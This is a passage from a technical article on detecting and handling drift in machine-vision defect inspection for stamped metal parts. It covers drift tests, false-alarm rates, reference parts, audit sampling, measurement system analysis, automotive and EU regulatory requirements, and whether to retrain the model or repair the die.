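Monitoring the classifier's confidence worked as well as monitoring the distance but required 14 repairs instead of 4. Mascha argues that operators would soon lose trust in a system that kept calling them for no apparent reason. On handwritten digits, monitoring the distance again required only 4 repairs but reached a lower accuracy of 98.2%, while monitoring confidence reached 99.3% with 18 repairs.

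In another test, he mixed in about 7,500 images from a second camera with different lighting and positioning. Without intervention, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 79.6%. When the software set aside every image whose distance exceeded that of 97% of the training images, accuracy on the rest was 93.8%. It was 89.0% when the software used confidence to choose which images to set aside.

That limit also sets aside about 3% of ordinary images. On the example line, this would be about 300 parts a day, which would roughly double the review station's work.

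Mascha writes that the system has run in production for over a year and, after several rounds of retraining, cut misclassifications by "multiple orders of magnitude", but he gives no production counts to support this. The published experiments are more informative, but they involve camera faults that a technician can correct, and realigning a camera does not undo die wear.

### Dust on the lens and a faster motor

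In *Handling Drift in Industrial Defect Detection Through MMD-Based Domain Adaptation*, Barberena, Saiz and Barandiaran tested four detectors on images of metal parts with simulated changes in brightness, vibration, sensor noise and airborne particles. The detectors included the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, MMD and a version of MMD with a learned kernel. An untrained neural network reduced each image to a single number before the tests.

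All four detectors gave p-values between 0.45 and 0.89 for the original images and 0.04 or less for every altered set. The researchers also measured their defect-finding model's mAP50 on the same images. This score combines precision and recall, and counts a defect as found if the model's box overlaps the true one enough.

| Simulated change | Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value | Defect-finding score (mAP50) |
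|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 84.2% |
| Brightness | 0.03 | 81.2% |
| Vibration | 0.03 | 76.6% |
| Noise | 0.04 | 74.1% |
| Particles | 0.03 | 45.6% |

The p-value was the same for a change that lowered performance by 3 points and one that lowered it by almost 39. A small p-value means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two sets, but it doesn't measure how large or harmful the difference is. Barberena and colleagues rank the detectors partly by how low their p-values were, which is a doubtful criterion for the same reason. They warn that the methods may do worse on subtler drift, such as gradual changes in sensor calibration or material properties.

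Luys and Verbeke designed a drift detector for small, low-memory computers beside the machine. An autoencoder produces a "disentangled" embedding, in which each number ideally describes a separate property of the input. The software stores the centre and variance of each class. It counts a new sample as drifted if any of its numbers differs from the centre of the predicted class by more than that class's variance. It raises an alarm when the share of drifted samples among the last few exceeds a threshold.

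The test of the new detector used vibration data from a motor with good, damaged and misaligned bearings, not images. Switching the motor between 10 and 30 revolutions per second served as the drift. The detector found all three switches, after 2.7 samples on average. D3, an established method that trains a classifier to separate old data from new, took 8.5 samples and missed one switch. The new detector was also 23 times faster and needed about 224 kilobytes of memory.

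These results come from a single dataset, which the researchers also used to tune both methods. In one of its two best settings, their detector checks the last 10 samples against a threshold of 5%, so a single odd sample triggers an alarm. That works when the motor speed triples but would be a nuisance on a press that occasionally produces a crooked sheet.

### False alarms add up

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. A plant that runs one every hour around the clock gets an average of 1.2 false alarms a day, and at least one on about 71% of days. If somebody has to walk to the line each time, they'll probably stop responding to the alarms.

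To limit false alarms to one a month, the plant can run an hourly test at a stricter level, about 0.14%. This raises the limit for *D* by about 40%, so the test needs roughly twice as many images to detect the same change. Mascha's limit of three standard deviations is about as strict. If batch averages follow a bell curve, about one in 740 exceeds it by chance. The example line makes 200 batches of 50 parts a day, so it would have a false alarm about every four days.

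These calculations assume that each window is a random sample from one unchanging distribution. Parts from one hour may all come from the same coil of steel, and coils differ slightly. If the reference window covers only a few coils, harmless differences between coils will exceed the limit more often than the nominal 5% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues left the strong correlation between neighbouring images for future work.

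In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms over simulated 30-day periods, using census records with 14 features each. He drew each day's batch at random from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. He repeated every experiment five times.

The population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, gave the worst results. It sorts values into bins, ten here, and sums (*q*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>) ln(*q*<sub>i</sub>/*p*<sub>i</sub>), where *p*<sub>i</sub> and *q*<sub>i</sub> are the shares of old and new data in bin *i*. By convention, a value above 0.2 triggers an alarm.

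| Records per day | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The figures are the average number of days with a false alarm, out of 30. With 50 records, each bin holds only about five, so the shares vary widely by chance. By a standard approximation, the index averages 9/50 = 0.18 for a single feature without drift, and with 14 features at least one will almost always exceed 0.2.

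A detector can also raise few false alarms because it is insensitive. When Singh gradually increased the ages in the records by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the drift days and PSI on 84%, while MMD with its default settings never raised one. The change affected one of 14 features, and a different kernel might have detected it, so this result does not show that MMD is a bad method in general.

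The low false-alarm rates for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test call for caution. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would give a false alarm on about 15 days in 30, but the reported figure is fewer than one. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but his tables list identical numbers with and without it. Perhaps the software applied a correction in both cases. The finding about PSI and small batches is more convincing because the arithmetic explains it.

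### A reference window that follows the wear

Some detectors keep one reference window permanently, while others regularly replace it with more recent data. A moving window avoids repeated alarms after a harmless, lasting change such as a new lamp, but it can also hide a gradual change.

Suppose die wear raises every part's score by 0.02 standard deviations a day, and the software compares samples of 1,000 images. If it compares each day with the day before, the true gap stays at about 0.008, far below the limit of 0.061, even after 50 days, when the scores have risen by a whole standard deviation. If it always compares with the first day instead, the gap passes the limit after about eight days. A moving reference window has the same weakness as an inspector who compares each part only with the last few hundred.

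Luys and Verbeke's detector combines both approaches. After each sample that looks normal, it moves the centre of the class halfway towards that sample. After ten such samples, the original centre contributes less than 0.1% to the current one, so the centre would quickly follow any slow drift. The detector therefore also checks how far the centre has moved from its original position. In principle, this should catch slow drift, but the bearing experiment included only sudden changes.

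A fixed reference causes a different problem when the plant regrinds its dies. If all the reference images come from the first day after a regrind, the alarm in this example goes off about eight days into every cycle, even if all the parts are still good. A reference that covers a whole cycle mixes sharp and worn edges, so images from a single day near the start or end of a cycle can differ from the mixture. It would make more sense to compare parts made 50,000 strokes after one regrind with parts made 50,000 strokes after earlier ones. The plant would have to store the stroke count with each image to do this.

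### Estimating accuracy without labels

An alarm does not show how many decisions are wrong, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence. If the model gives its chosen labels an average probability of 97%, its estimated accuracy is 97%. This estimate is reliable only if the model's probabilities match its accuracy on the new images, which they did not on the bottle line described earlier.

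Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence. An engineer first chooses a threshold *t* so that, on labelled validation images,

share of images with confidence below *t* = share of images the model gets wrong

The estimated error rate on the line is then the share of new images with confidence below *t*. Suppose the model gets 20 of 1,000 validation images wrong and its 20 least confident predictions are those below 0.81, so *t* is 0.81. If 7% of today's images have confidence below 0.81, the estimated error rate is 7%. The low-confidence predictions need not be the wrong ones, as long as their number rises and falls with the number of errors.

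Garg and colleagues tested the method on photographs, satellite images, text and other data, and compared the estimates with the true accuracy. This table shows the average error of the estimates in percentage points, for the version that measures confidence by entropy, which takes all of the model's probabilities into account:

| New data | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
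| Everyday photographs, newly collected | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, unseen subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, unseen subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the last two cases, the model was trained on some subtypes of a broad class and tested on others. The closest equivalents in a factory are a new variant of a part or a new form of defect. The thresholded method was still the best of those compared, but its estimates were off by 11 to 18 points, too much to be of much use to a quality engineer.

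When defects are rare, even a small error in estimating accuracy can hide a large loss of recall. On the example line, the worn die lowers recall from 95% to 50%, but overall accuracy falls only from 98% to 97%. The best estimate in the table is typically off by 0.8 points, so it could easily miss that drop in accuracy.

The paper also proves that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of drift. Labelled training data and unlabelled new images determine a model's accuracy only if some further assumption fixes *P*(*y* | *x*) on the line. Suppose the example line starts rejecting 386 parts a day instead of 293. Under covariate shift, a rejected part is as likely to be defective as before, so about 125 of the 386 are defective and 5 defective parts escape. Under label shift, as with the brittle steel described earlier, 190 of the rejects are defective and 10 defective parts escape.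 Because the reject count is the same in both cases, only labels from the review station could tell the two apart.

Garg and colleagues also report that, in a simplified model with two features, their method overestimates accuracy if the new examples lie closer to the boundary between the classes than the training examples did. Burrs slightly over the limit are examples of this kind.

### Harmless changes and invisible ones

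A plant usually wants to know whether to stop the line, and a test on unlabelled images can't determine that. Rabanser and colleagues compared photographs of 100 objects taken from one half of the viewing angles with photographs from the other half. Their test correctly detected a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on both. The test also raised an alarm for the original training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which should have come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, which made no difference to the classifier.

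They suggest a way to judge whether a change is harmful. A second classifier learns to tell old images from new ones, a person labels the new images that it distinguishes most confidently, and an engineer checks how often the original model is right on them. In their experiments, a good approximation required labels for only a hundredth to a thousandth of the images. That could be as few as 10 to 100 labels for a day's production on the example line, but the method still needs those labels to judge harm.

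Concept drift that leaves the images unchanged, as in the earlier example of burrs seen from above, raises no alarm. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues note in *Time to Retrain?* (2024) that many methods described as concept drift detectors monitor only *P*(*x*) and assume that *P*(*y* | *x*) changes at the same time. When only *P*(*y* | *x*) changes, a larger window or a more sensitive test does not help.

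## Checking the model with reference parts and sampled human inspection

Comparing images cannot show whether a part meets its specification, so someone has to determine the true condition of at least some parts. A plant can run parts of known condition past the camera or measure parts the model has accepted. It can also monitor the die directly with gauges and press sensors.

### What a reference part tests

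At the start of a shift, an operator might feed in two good sheets and three bad ones: one with a missing hole, one with a split and one with a burr over the limit. If the software accepts the good sheets and rejects the bad ones, production starts. A supplier manual from the car-parts company SMR (2024) passes on a similar General Motors rule, which requires suppliers to test error-proofing devices "to failure or simulated failure" at least at the start of each shift, or as the control plan specifies.

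This test catches a dead lamp, a camera knocked out of position, the wrong model version or a jammed reject gate, but it can easily miss a smaller fault. Suppose one of the bad reference parts on the example line scores three standard deviations above the threshold. If a dirty lens lowered every score by 2.9 standard deviations, the software would still reject this part, but recall would fall from 95% to about 10%. Parts that score only slightly above the threshold make a more sensitive test. The plant should also record the scores, because a falling score gives a warning before the decision changes.

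Repeating the test on the same defective parts adds less evidence about recall than testing new ones would. If 20 defective parts were a random sample of all defective parts, rejecting all 20 would show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 86%. Testing them once per shift, three shifts a day, would add 21,900 correct rejections of the same 20 parts to the log in a year.

### Why an old reference set keeps passing

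Because the reference parts and the model stay the same, the model's scores on those parts barely change as long as the camera and lamps are stable, whatever happens to the die.

In the earlier example of burrs seen from above, a part with a 4-pixel band is good if it comes from the sharp die and defective if it comes from the worn one. The reference part comes from the sharp die, so passing it is correct, and the model gets a perfect test result every morning even though its recall is 50%.

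After a design change, the model can pass a reference test by giving the wrong answer. If the customer has lowered the scratch limit from 0.5 to 0.3 mm, a reference part with a 0.4 mm scratch is now defective. If the part is still tagged "good", the test counts the model as correct when it accepts the part.

A stable set of reference parts is still useful for finding the cause of a change in scores. If the scores of the reference parts and the live parts move together, the camera or the lighting has probably changed, but if only the live scores move, the live parts themselves have probably changed.

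A plant could therefore keep a permanent set to test the camera and a second set that it renews regularly. For the second set, an engineer takes parts from every die and cavity at the start, middle and end of a regrind cycle, and measures them with a gauge. The set should include parts slightly above and slightly below each limit, and any escapes that customers or assemblers have found. The engineer collects new parts whenever a die is added, an insert is replaced or a drawing is revised. If a limit changes, the engineer also checks every old tag.

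The engineer shouldn't choose the good parts from those the model accepted and the bad ones from those it rejected. Such a set would contain no bad parts that the model had missed, so the model would be guaranteed to pass. Handling also wears the reference parts. A part run once per shift, three shifts a day, goes through the machine 1,095 times a year, and a bad part that picks up extra scratches becomes easier to reject. Somebody has to remeasure the parts from time to time.

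### How many accepted parts to check

An audit sample consists of parts drawn at random from those the model accepted. If a share *p* of accepted parts is defective and a perfect checker examines *n* of them, the probability of finding at least one defect is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

On the example line, *p* is 5/9,707 (0.05%) with the sharp die and 100/9,704 (1.03%) with the worn one. The table shows the chance that the checker would find at least one defect, or at least two, in a day.

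| Parts checked a day | One or more, sharp die | One or more, worn die | Two or more, sharp die | Two or more, worn die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0% | 64.5% | 0.1% | 27.6% |
| 300 | 14.3% | 95.5% | 1.1% | 81.6% |
| 1,000 | 40.3% | Almost 100% | 9.5% | Almost 100% |

If a plant checks 300 parts a day and investigates every defect, it will start an investigation about once a week even when nothing is wrong. If it investigates only after finding two defects in one day, false alarms come about once every three months, and it still has a 97% chance of reacting to the worn die within two days. Checking 300 parts takes five hours at a minute per part.

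Proving that the rate is low takes far more parts. A sample without any defects shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p* if

*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

For a rate of 0.05%, this comes to about 6,000 parts, or 20 days of checking 300 a day. The press makes 200,000 parts in that time, so the die's edge may be in quite different condition for the first and last parts in the sample. Even with the sharp die, the example line would nearly always fail this test, because a sample of 6,000 has only a 5% chance of containing no defects if the true rate is 0.05%. A more realistic target for a single day is 1%, which takes 299 parts with none defective.

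The sample also provides an estimate of daily escapes, which the review station's records lack. If the checker finds 3 defects in 300 parts from the worn die, the estimate is 3/300 × 9,704, or 97 escapes a day. With 100 confirmed defects among the rejects, estimated recall is 100/197, or 51%, close to the true 50%. But the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 26% to 83%, so a daily sample of 300, though large enough to raise an alarm, is too small to measure recall well. Ten days of samples at the same rate would narrow the interval to roughly 41% to 60%.

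The software should choose the parts at random throughout the day, because a checker who takes the first 300 of a shift will miss a punch that chips at noon. Recording each part's cavity also helps. With eight cavities, three defects would all come from the same one by chance only 1 time in 64.

### Checkers who make mistakes

Suppose the checker catches a share *s* of the defective parts and wrongly flags a share *g* of the good ones. The share of the sample that the checker flags is then

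*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*g*

If *s* is 80%, the industry average given earlier, and *g* is zero, the checker finds at least one defect in a sample of 300 on 92% of days with the worn die, down from 95%. If the checker catches 80% of familiar defects but only 10% of the new burrs, this falls to 34%. Showing that a rate is low also takes more parts, because *n* grows by a factor of 1/*s*. The required sample rises from 6,000 parts to 7,500 at *s* = 80% and 60,000 at *s* = 10%.

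False findings are easier to deal with. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of good parts, there will be about three false findings a day, and a technician can remeasure those few parts with a gauge. If nobody does this, the engineer can solve the equation for *p*:

*p* = (*q* − *g*)/(*s* − *g*)

The correction formula works only if *s* and *g* are known for the defects the line is making now. When a defect is new, *s* is the less certain of the two. For burrs, giving the checker a height gauge is better than using the formula.

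Someone checking accepted parts also faces the low-prevalence problem described earlier. A plant could reduce it by mixing the 300 audit parts with the day's 293 rejects at the review station, without telling the reviewer which are which. About one part in six would then be defective, which may keep the reviewer more alert, although most of those defects would be of familiar kinds.

### Sampling doubtful parts more heavily

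A plant can sample more heavily from accepted parts with low confidence scores instead of sampling evenly. Suppose the checker examines 150 of the 500 accepted parts with the lowest scores and 150 of the other 9,204. The number of defects the checker finds depends on how many of the worn die's 100 escapes are among those 500.

| Escapes among the 500 doubtful parts | Found by 300 even checks | Found by 150 + 150 checks |
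|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.1 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

The gain is large if the model is unsure about the new defects. If it passes them all with high confidence, the heavier sampling of low-confidence parts halves the number of defects found. On the stick and bottle lines described earlier, most wrong predictions were confident. Jourdan and colleagues also found that the reliability of the confidence values varied more between repeated training runs once the data had drifted, so confidence is an unreliable basis for choosing the sample.

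Uneven sampling biases the simple average. In the first row, 18.7 defects in 300 parts suggests that 6.2% of accepted parts are defective, when the true figure is 1.03%. To correct this, the engineer multiplies the finds in each group by the group's size and divides by the number checked:

escapes = 500 × (finds in doubtful group)/150 + 9,204 × (finds in the rest)/150

Each escape found in the doubtful group counts as about 3, and each one found in the rest counts as about 61. With 18 found in the doubtful group, the estimate is 60 if the checker finds none in the rest and 121 if the checker finds one. The estimate is right on average, but its typical error is about 50 parts, hardly better than the 56 for even sampling. Sampling doubtful parts more heavily therefore mainly helps to find examples of defects. If the plant checked only the doubtful parts, its estimate would miss 40 of the 100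 escapes, and no weighting could correct for that.

### Gauges, press force and stroke counts

As noted earlier, a gauge can show wear before any part is defective. One way to plot its readings is an X-bar and R chart, which tracks the average of each small group of parts and its range, the largest value minus the smallest. For initial process studies with these charts, the General Motors rules in SMR's manual require at least 25 groups of at least four parts. For groups of four, the control limits for the average are

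overall average ± 0.73 × average range

Suppose burrs average 0.060 mm, with an average range of 0.012 mm, which gives control limits of 0.051 and 0.069 mm. If burrs grow by 0.001 mm every 1,000 strokes, the average reaches the upper limit after about 9,000 strokes. With a specification limit of 0.10 mm, fewer than one part in 700 is defective until about 22,500 strokes, so the plant has time to plan a regrind. But an ordinary chart would signal in every regrind cycle, so it makes more sense to compare parts made at the same stroke count after each regrind, as with images.

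A press with a force sensor can measure the force of every stroke. A rounded edge bends the sheet further before cutting it, so wear should change the force curve, but so does switching to a different coil of steel. The usual estimate of cutting force is the length of the cut times the sheet's thickness times its shear strength. For a 400 mm cut through 1 mm steel with a shear strength of 300 MPa, this gives 120 kN. A coil that is 5% stronger adds 6 kN, while 1 mm of the cutting edge accounts for only 0.3 kN. A force monitor could therefore easily miss a small chip that leaves a mark on every part.

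The stroke count since the last regrind is a poor guide to wear on its own, but it is easy to record and helps decide when to check. A plant could draw more audit parts late in the cycle, with the same weighting as for doubtful parts.

Each of these checks responds to different problems:

| Problem | Reference parts | Audit sample | Burr gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens lowers all scores | Scores fall | More defects | No change |
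| Worn die, burr height not visible to the camera | No change | More defects | Taller burrs |
| Tighter scratch limit, old tags on reference parts | No change | More defects, if the checker knows the new limit | No change |
| Chipped punch marks the face of the part | No change | More defects | Probably no change |

The audit sample covers the widest range of problems, but it needs the most work and usually detects a worn edge only after defective parts have shipped.

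### Measurement system analysis and kappa

Carmakers expect a plant to study how far it can trust the results from a gauge, an inspector or a camera before relying on them, which is called measurement system analysis. The standard study for gauges is gauge R&R, which measures repeatability (whether the same person gets the same result again) and reproducibility (whether different people get the same result). Motherson's *Appendix L Ford CSR* requires a gauge R&R study for every gauge that checks Ford parts under the control plan.

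A defect classifier gives a verdict instead of a measurement. For such systems, the manual of the Automotive Industry Action Group, AIAG (2010), lists two methods, signal detection and hypothesis-test analyses. The second kind typically compares verdicts using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of parts on which two sets of verdicts agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

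Like F1, kappa depends on the mix of parts. Suppose an engineer compares the example line's model with a gauge on 50 good and 50 defective parts. They agree on 96.5% of the parts, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.93. On the line's actual output, they agree on 98.0%, but chance agreement is 96.1% because nearly all parts are good, so kappa is only 0.48. With the worn die, kappa on the line's output falls to 0.39, but repeating the study with the original 100 parts will still give 0.93.

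Repeatability can also make a model look better than it is, because a model can be perfectly repeatable and consistently wrong. Software with fixed parameters normally gives the same image the same score, so its result for a part can change only if the part sits differently under the camera. Two human checkers can likewise have a kappa of 1 with each other while both overlooking the same burr, so the study needs a gauge to establish each part's true condition.

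Signal detection identifies the range of true values in which the verdicts are inconsistent. It would expose the burr problem if the study included parts from both dies, but not if all the parts came from the sharp die. The model rejects a part from the sharp die with a 0.12 mm burr, which has a 6-pixel band, but passes a part from the worn die with the same burr height, which has a 4-pixel band.

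### Do carmakers require checks of accepted parts?

The automotive standard IATF 16949 took effect in January 2017, according to VDA QMC's *FAQs and SIs of the IATF*. Carmakers add their own requirements, which certified suppliers have to consider (IATF Global Oversight, 2025).

The General Motors rules come close to requiring an audit sample. They call for quality checks on every shift and final inspection of all finished product before shipping, but the inspection may be "100% inspection or less based on risk". They set no sample size and do not require the check to be independent of the camera. A plant could plausibly argue that the camera is the final inspection, in which case nobody would have to look at the parts it accepts. The rules also call for suppliers to increase checks after events such as a launch, a major change, a shutdown or customer feedback, but they do not list gradual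 die wear.

The shift test applies to error-proofing devices, and the supplier has to keep a list of them. The test may not apply if a plant lists its classifier only as inspection equipment. If the classifier is listed as an error-proofing device, running old reference parts every morning would satisfy the wording of the requirement.

These rules are changing. SMR's manual uses the August 2023 edition of the General Motors requirements, while SMP Automotive's *General Motors Customer Specific Requirements for Suppliers* (2025) is based on the October 2025 edition. IATF France says a second edition of IATF 16949 is planned for mid-2027, which may incorporate requirements that several carmakers share.

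### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two conditions that matter for industrial products. The system must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product must require a conformity assessment by an outside body.

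Most inspection cameras probably do not meet the first condition. The draft describes a safety component as part of the regulated product, but a camera that inspects car brackets stays in the factory. On that reading, the camera is not a safety component of the car, even if a defect it misses could cause an accident. However, the draft has no example of a factory inspection camera, and the European Commission says the draft's examples are not exhaustive.

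*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, narrowed the rule. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that looks for scratches on a hidden bracket is clearly not covered. A vision system built into a press could be covered if it also stops the machine when someone's hand is in danger and the press needs a third-party assessment. Drift matters legally for such systems because the Commission's draft counts false negatives and "performance instability or drift" as possible malfunctions.

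The high-risk duties for these products apply from 2 August 2028. For machinery, the new regulation moves most of these duties out of the AI Act and into the EU's machinery law, where the Commission must add equivalent requirements by the same date. Systems on the market before then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The regulation does not specify whether retraining a model on parts from a worn die counts as such a change.

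## Retraining the model or repairing the die

After a drift alarm, a plant can repair the die, update the model, or do both. Updating the model is often easier because it needs no toolmaker and the press can keep running. But if the parts have become defective, an update can stop the alarm without fixing the fault.

### How a refreshed detector comes to accept worn-die parts

This risk is greatest with an anomaly detector, because every part in its training data counts as good. Suppose a detector in effect measures burr height. Just after a regrind, burrs average 0.060 mm with a standard deviation of 0.006 mm, and they grow by 0.001 mm every 1,000 strokes. The specification limit is 0.10 mm. The detector flags any part more than three standard deviations above the average of its training parts, so its threshold is initially 0.078 mm. The table compares this original detector with one that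 engineers have just retrained on the latest parts.

| Strokes since regrind | Average burr | Parts over the limit | Flagged by original detector | Flagged by refreshed detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 mm | Almost none | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.080 mm | 0.04% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.090 mm | 5% | 98% | 0.1% |
| 40,000 | 0.100 mm | 50% | Almost 100% | 0.1% |

At 40,000 strokes, half the parts are defective and the refreshed detector flags about one in 740, as it did on the first day.

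Leaving the original detector alone doesn't work either, because at 20,000 strokes it flags 63% of the parts, although only about one in 2,300 is over the limit. Updating it makes sense at that point, provided somebody has measured the new training parts and left out any with burrs above 0.10 mm. At 40,000 strokes, the die needs regrinding.

### Measuring recent parts before choosing

Whether to retrain the model or repair the die depends on whether recent parts still meet the specification. If the scores of the reference parts have also shifted, the camera or lamp is the likely cause, and a technician should fix that first. Otherwise, an engineer measures a random sample of recent parts, both accepted and rejected, and compares the results with the model's decisions.

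| Recent parts | Model's decisions | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the specification | Right | Leave both alone and adjust the alarm |
| Meet the specification | Many false rejects | Update the model with measured good parts |
| Too many defective | Right | Repair the die |
| Too many defective | Many escapes | Hold the stock, repair the die, and add measured defective parts to the training set |

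When die wear causes a defect that the model doesn't recognise, the plant needs to repair the die and retrain the model, because the die will wear again and the model should recognise the defect next time. If the customer has changed the acceptance limit, the plant should judge parts against the new limit. The die may then be fine and the model's labels out of date.

Counting defective parts is a slow way to apply this rule. A sample of 300 from the example line's whole output contains about 3 defective parts with the sharp die and 6 with the worn one, and chance could easily produce that difference. Measuring burrs takes far fewer parts. The average of 25 burrs has a typical error of only 0.0012 mm, which is small enough to distinguish a die at 0.080 mm from one at 0.090 mm. To keep defects below about one in 740, the plant should regrind before the average comes within three standard deviations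 of the limit, which happens here at 0.082 mm, or 22,000 strokes.

### Self-labelling

Updating the model requires labels, and measuring parts to get them takes time. In self-labelling, engineers skip the measuring and retrain the model on its own predictions as if they were correct.

Retraining on production labels would quickly go wrong on the example line of 10,000 parts a day. With the worn die, the model rejects 296 parts, of which 196 are good, so about two thirds of its "defective" labels are wrong. The review station can correct those labels, but the 100 defective parts that the model passes never reach it, and 95 of them have the new kind of burr. The retraining set would therefore contain 95 new burrs labelled "good" for every five labelled "defective", and an update would train the model to pass them more confidently.

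Abbassi and colleagues tried to make self-labelling safer for the popsicle-stick and glass-bottle models that had failed in production. Their system logs every image with the model's label and confidence, and periodically retrains the model on the images that pass two filters. The first rejects images with low-confidence labels, and the second rejects images that look too different from the originals. The second filter describes each image by 64 numbers from an autoencoder and by a histogram of the pixels in each brightness range of each colour. An isolation forest, the outlier method described earlier, then flags unusual descriptions. To tune this filter, the researchers blurred, brightened and sharpened the original images, and chose settings that accepted the mild changes and rejected the severe ones.

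The filters had this effect on the production images:

| | Sticks | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before filtering | 23.8% | 32.8% |
| Images that passed both filters | 59.2% | 36.9% |
| Wrong labels among those images | 15% | 15% |
| Share of all wrong labels that got through | 37% | 17% |

According to the paper's summary, less than 9% of the wrongly labelled data remained. That figure is a share of all production images. About one in seven of the images used to retrain the model was wrongly labelled.

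Retraining started from the existing model and ran for at most 50 passes through the data instead of 200, to limit how far the model could move from what it had learned. These are the F1 scores before and after:

| | Sticks, original validation images | Sticks, production | Bottles, original validation images | Bottles, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 93.2% | 45.8% | 93.3% | 76.6% |
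| Retrained without filters | 91.7% | 48.8% | 80.2% | 71.4% |
| Retrained with filters | 88.0% | 59.7% | 93.8% | 79.1% |

Unfiltered retraining made the bottle model worse on both old and new images. With the filters, the stick model gained 14 points in production and lost 5 on its original images, while the bottle model improved slightly on both.

The filters clearly helped, but neither update fixed the inspection. The updated stick model would fall short of the 90% validation score the engineering team required for on-site trials. The production scores may also be too favourable, because they cover the whole production set, including images used to train the updated models.

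Self-labelling helped the bottle model adjust to different light but taught it nothing useful about the new open mark. The filters removed most of the bottles with the mark, so the model retrained mainly on familiar bottles under the different light. Abbassi and colleagues conclude that even repeated cycles would not teach a model a defect unlike those in its original training images.

For the sticks, the experts advised deploying the updated model while alerting the maintenance team to the damaged printer. The updated model is a reasonable stopgap, since the next prints would probably be smudged too. But once the printer works again, the original model is 5 points better, so the plant should switch back.

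Hand labelling might have been easier. The Siemens workers described earlier took about 5 seconds an image, and at that pace one person could label all 455 bottle images, including those with the open mark, in under 40 minutes.

### Sending suspected new defects to people

Sun and colleagues use human labels, but only for parts that look like a new type of defect. Their classifier gives a probability for each known class, meaning good parts and each known type of defect. A second model, the new-defect detector, turns these probabilities into a score that is high for familiar parts and low for unfamiliar ones. The system then repeats four steps for each batch:

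1. The detector selects the parts whose score is below a threshold.
2. People at the inspection station label those parts and name any new type of defect.
3. The classifier and detector retrain on the new labels, together with a fixed number of stored examples of each old class.
4. The software resets the threshold so that the detector catches a chosen share of unfamiliar parts, such as 80%.

The training loss in step 3 includes a penalty for changing parameters that matter for the old classes:

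*λ* Σ<sub>k</sub> *F*<sub>k</sub> (*θ*<sub>k</sub> − *θ*<sub>k</sub><sup>old</sup>)²

*θ*<sub>k</sub> is one of the network's parameters, *F*<sub>k</sub> measures how sensitive the loss is to it, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Parameters with a large *F*<sub>k</sub> stay near their old values, while the others can change to fit the new defect.

The detector must also be trained on unfamiliar parts, which nobody has yet, so Sun and colleagues leave one known type of defect out of the classifier's training and use it as a stand-in. In a test on handwritten digits, the detector recognised new digits when the stand-ins were real images of other digits, but failed when they were images altered by an algorithm to confuse the network.

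They then tested the method on a long wooden part, scanned with a 3D laser. They first trained the classifier on normal surfaces, small dents and corner cracks. The next batch added rough texture and the one after added long cracks, with 8,000 training samples of each. The detector picked out 4,940 of the texture samples (62%) and 5,643 of the long cracks (71%). After both updates, the classifier labelled 93.25% of the test samples correctly. Most errors confused one defect with another. For example, it labelled 246 long cracks as corner cracks. It labelled only one of 8,000 defective samples as normal.

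That last result is probably too good. Each sample was a cluster of 300 scanned points within 10 mm of a centre, and the researchers drew 10,000 centres per class from the marked areas of the scan. Many test samples must therefore overlap with training samples from the same dent or crack.

Sun and colleagues argue that the detector can miss half the examples of a new defect and still work, because a batch with 10,000 examples would leave 5,000 for labelling. Few plants would let a die produce that many defective parts. The worn die in the running example makes 100 parts with new burrs a day, so a detector that picked out half of them would take 100 days to collect 5,000. The detector is also likely to miss the examples that most resemble familiar parts, rather than a random half, and the plant keeps shipping the ones it misses.

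The method also assumes that the inspection station labels every part correctly. Suppose the detector sends 60 of the day's 100 new burrs for labelling. If people catch 80% of them, the retraining set gets 48 correct labels and 12 wrong ones. If people catch only 10%, as they might with burrs barely over the limit, the set gets 6 correct labels and 54 wrong ones. Retraining on those labels would make the model worse, so the station needs a gauge for defects that people miss this often.

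### Ten levels of simulated drift on magnetic tiles

The most direct test of repeated updating comes from Weatherly and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, who compared six anomaly detectors on images of magnetic tiles. The tiles have defects such as cracks, breaks and blowholes (small cavities). To simulate drift, the researchers edited the images at ten levels of increasing strength, in three separate series:

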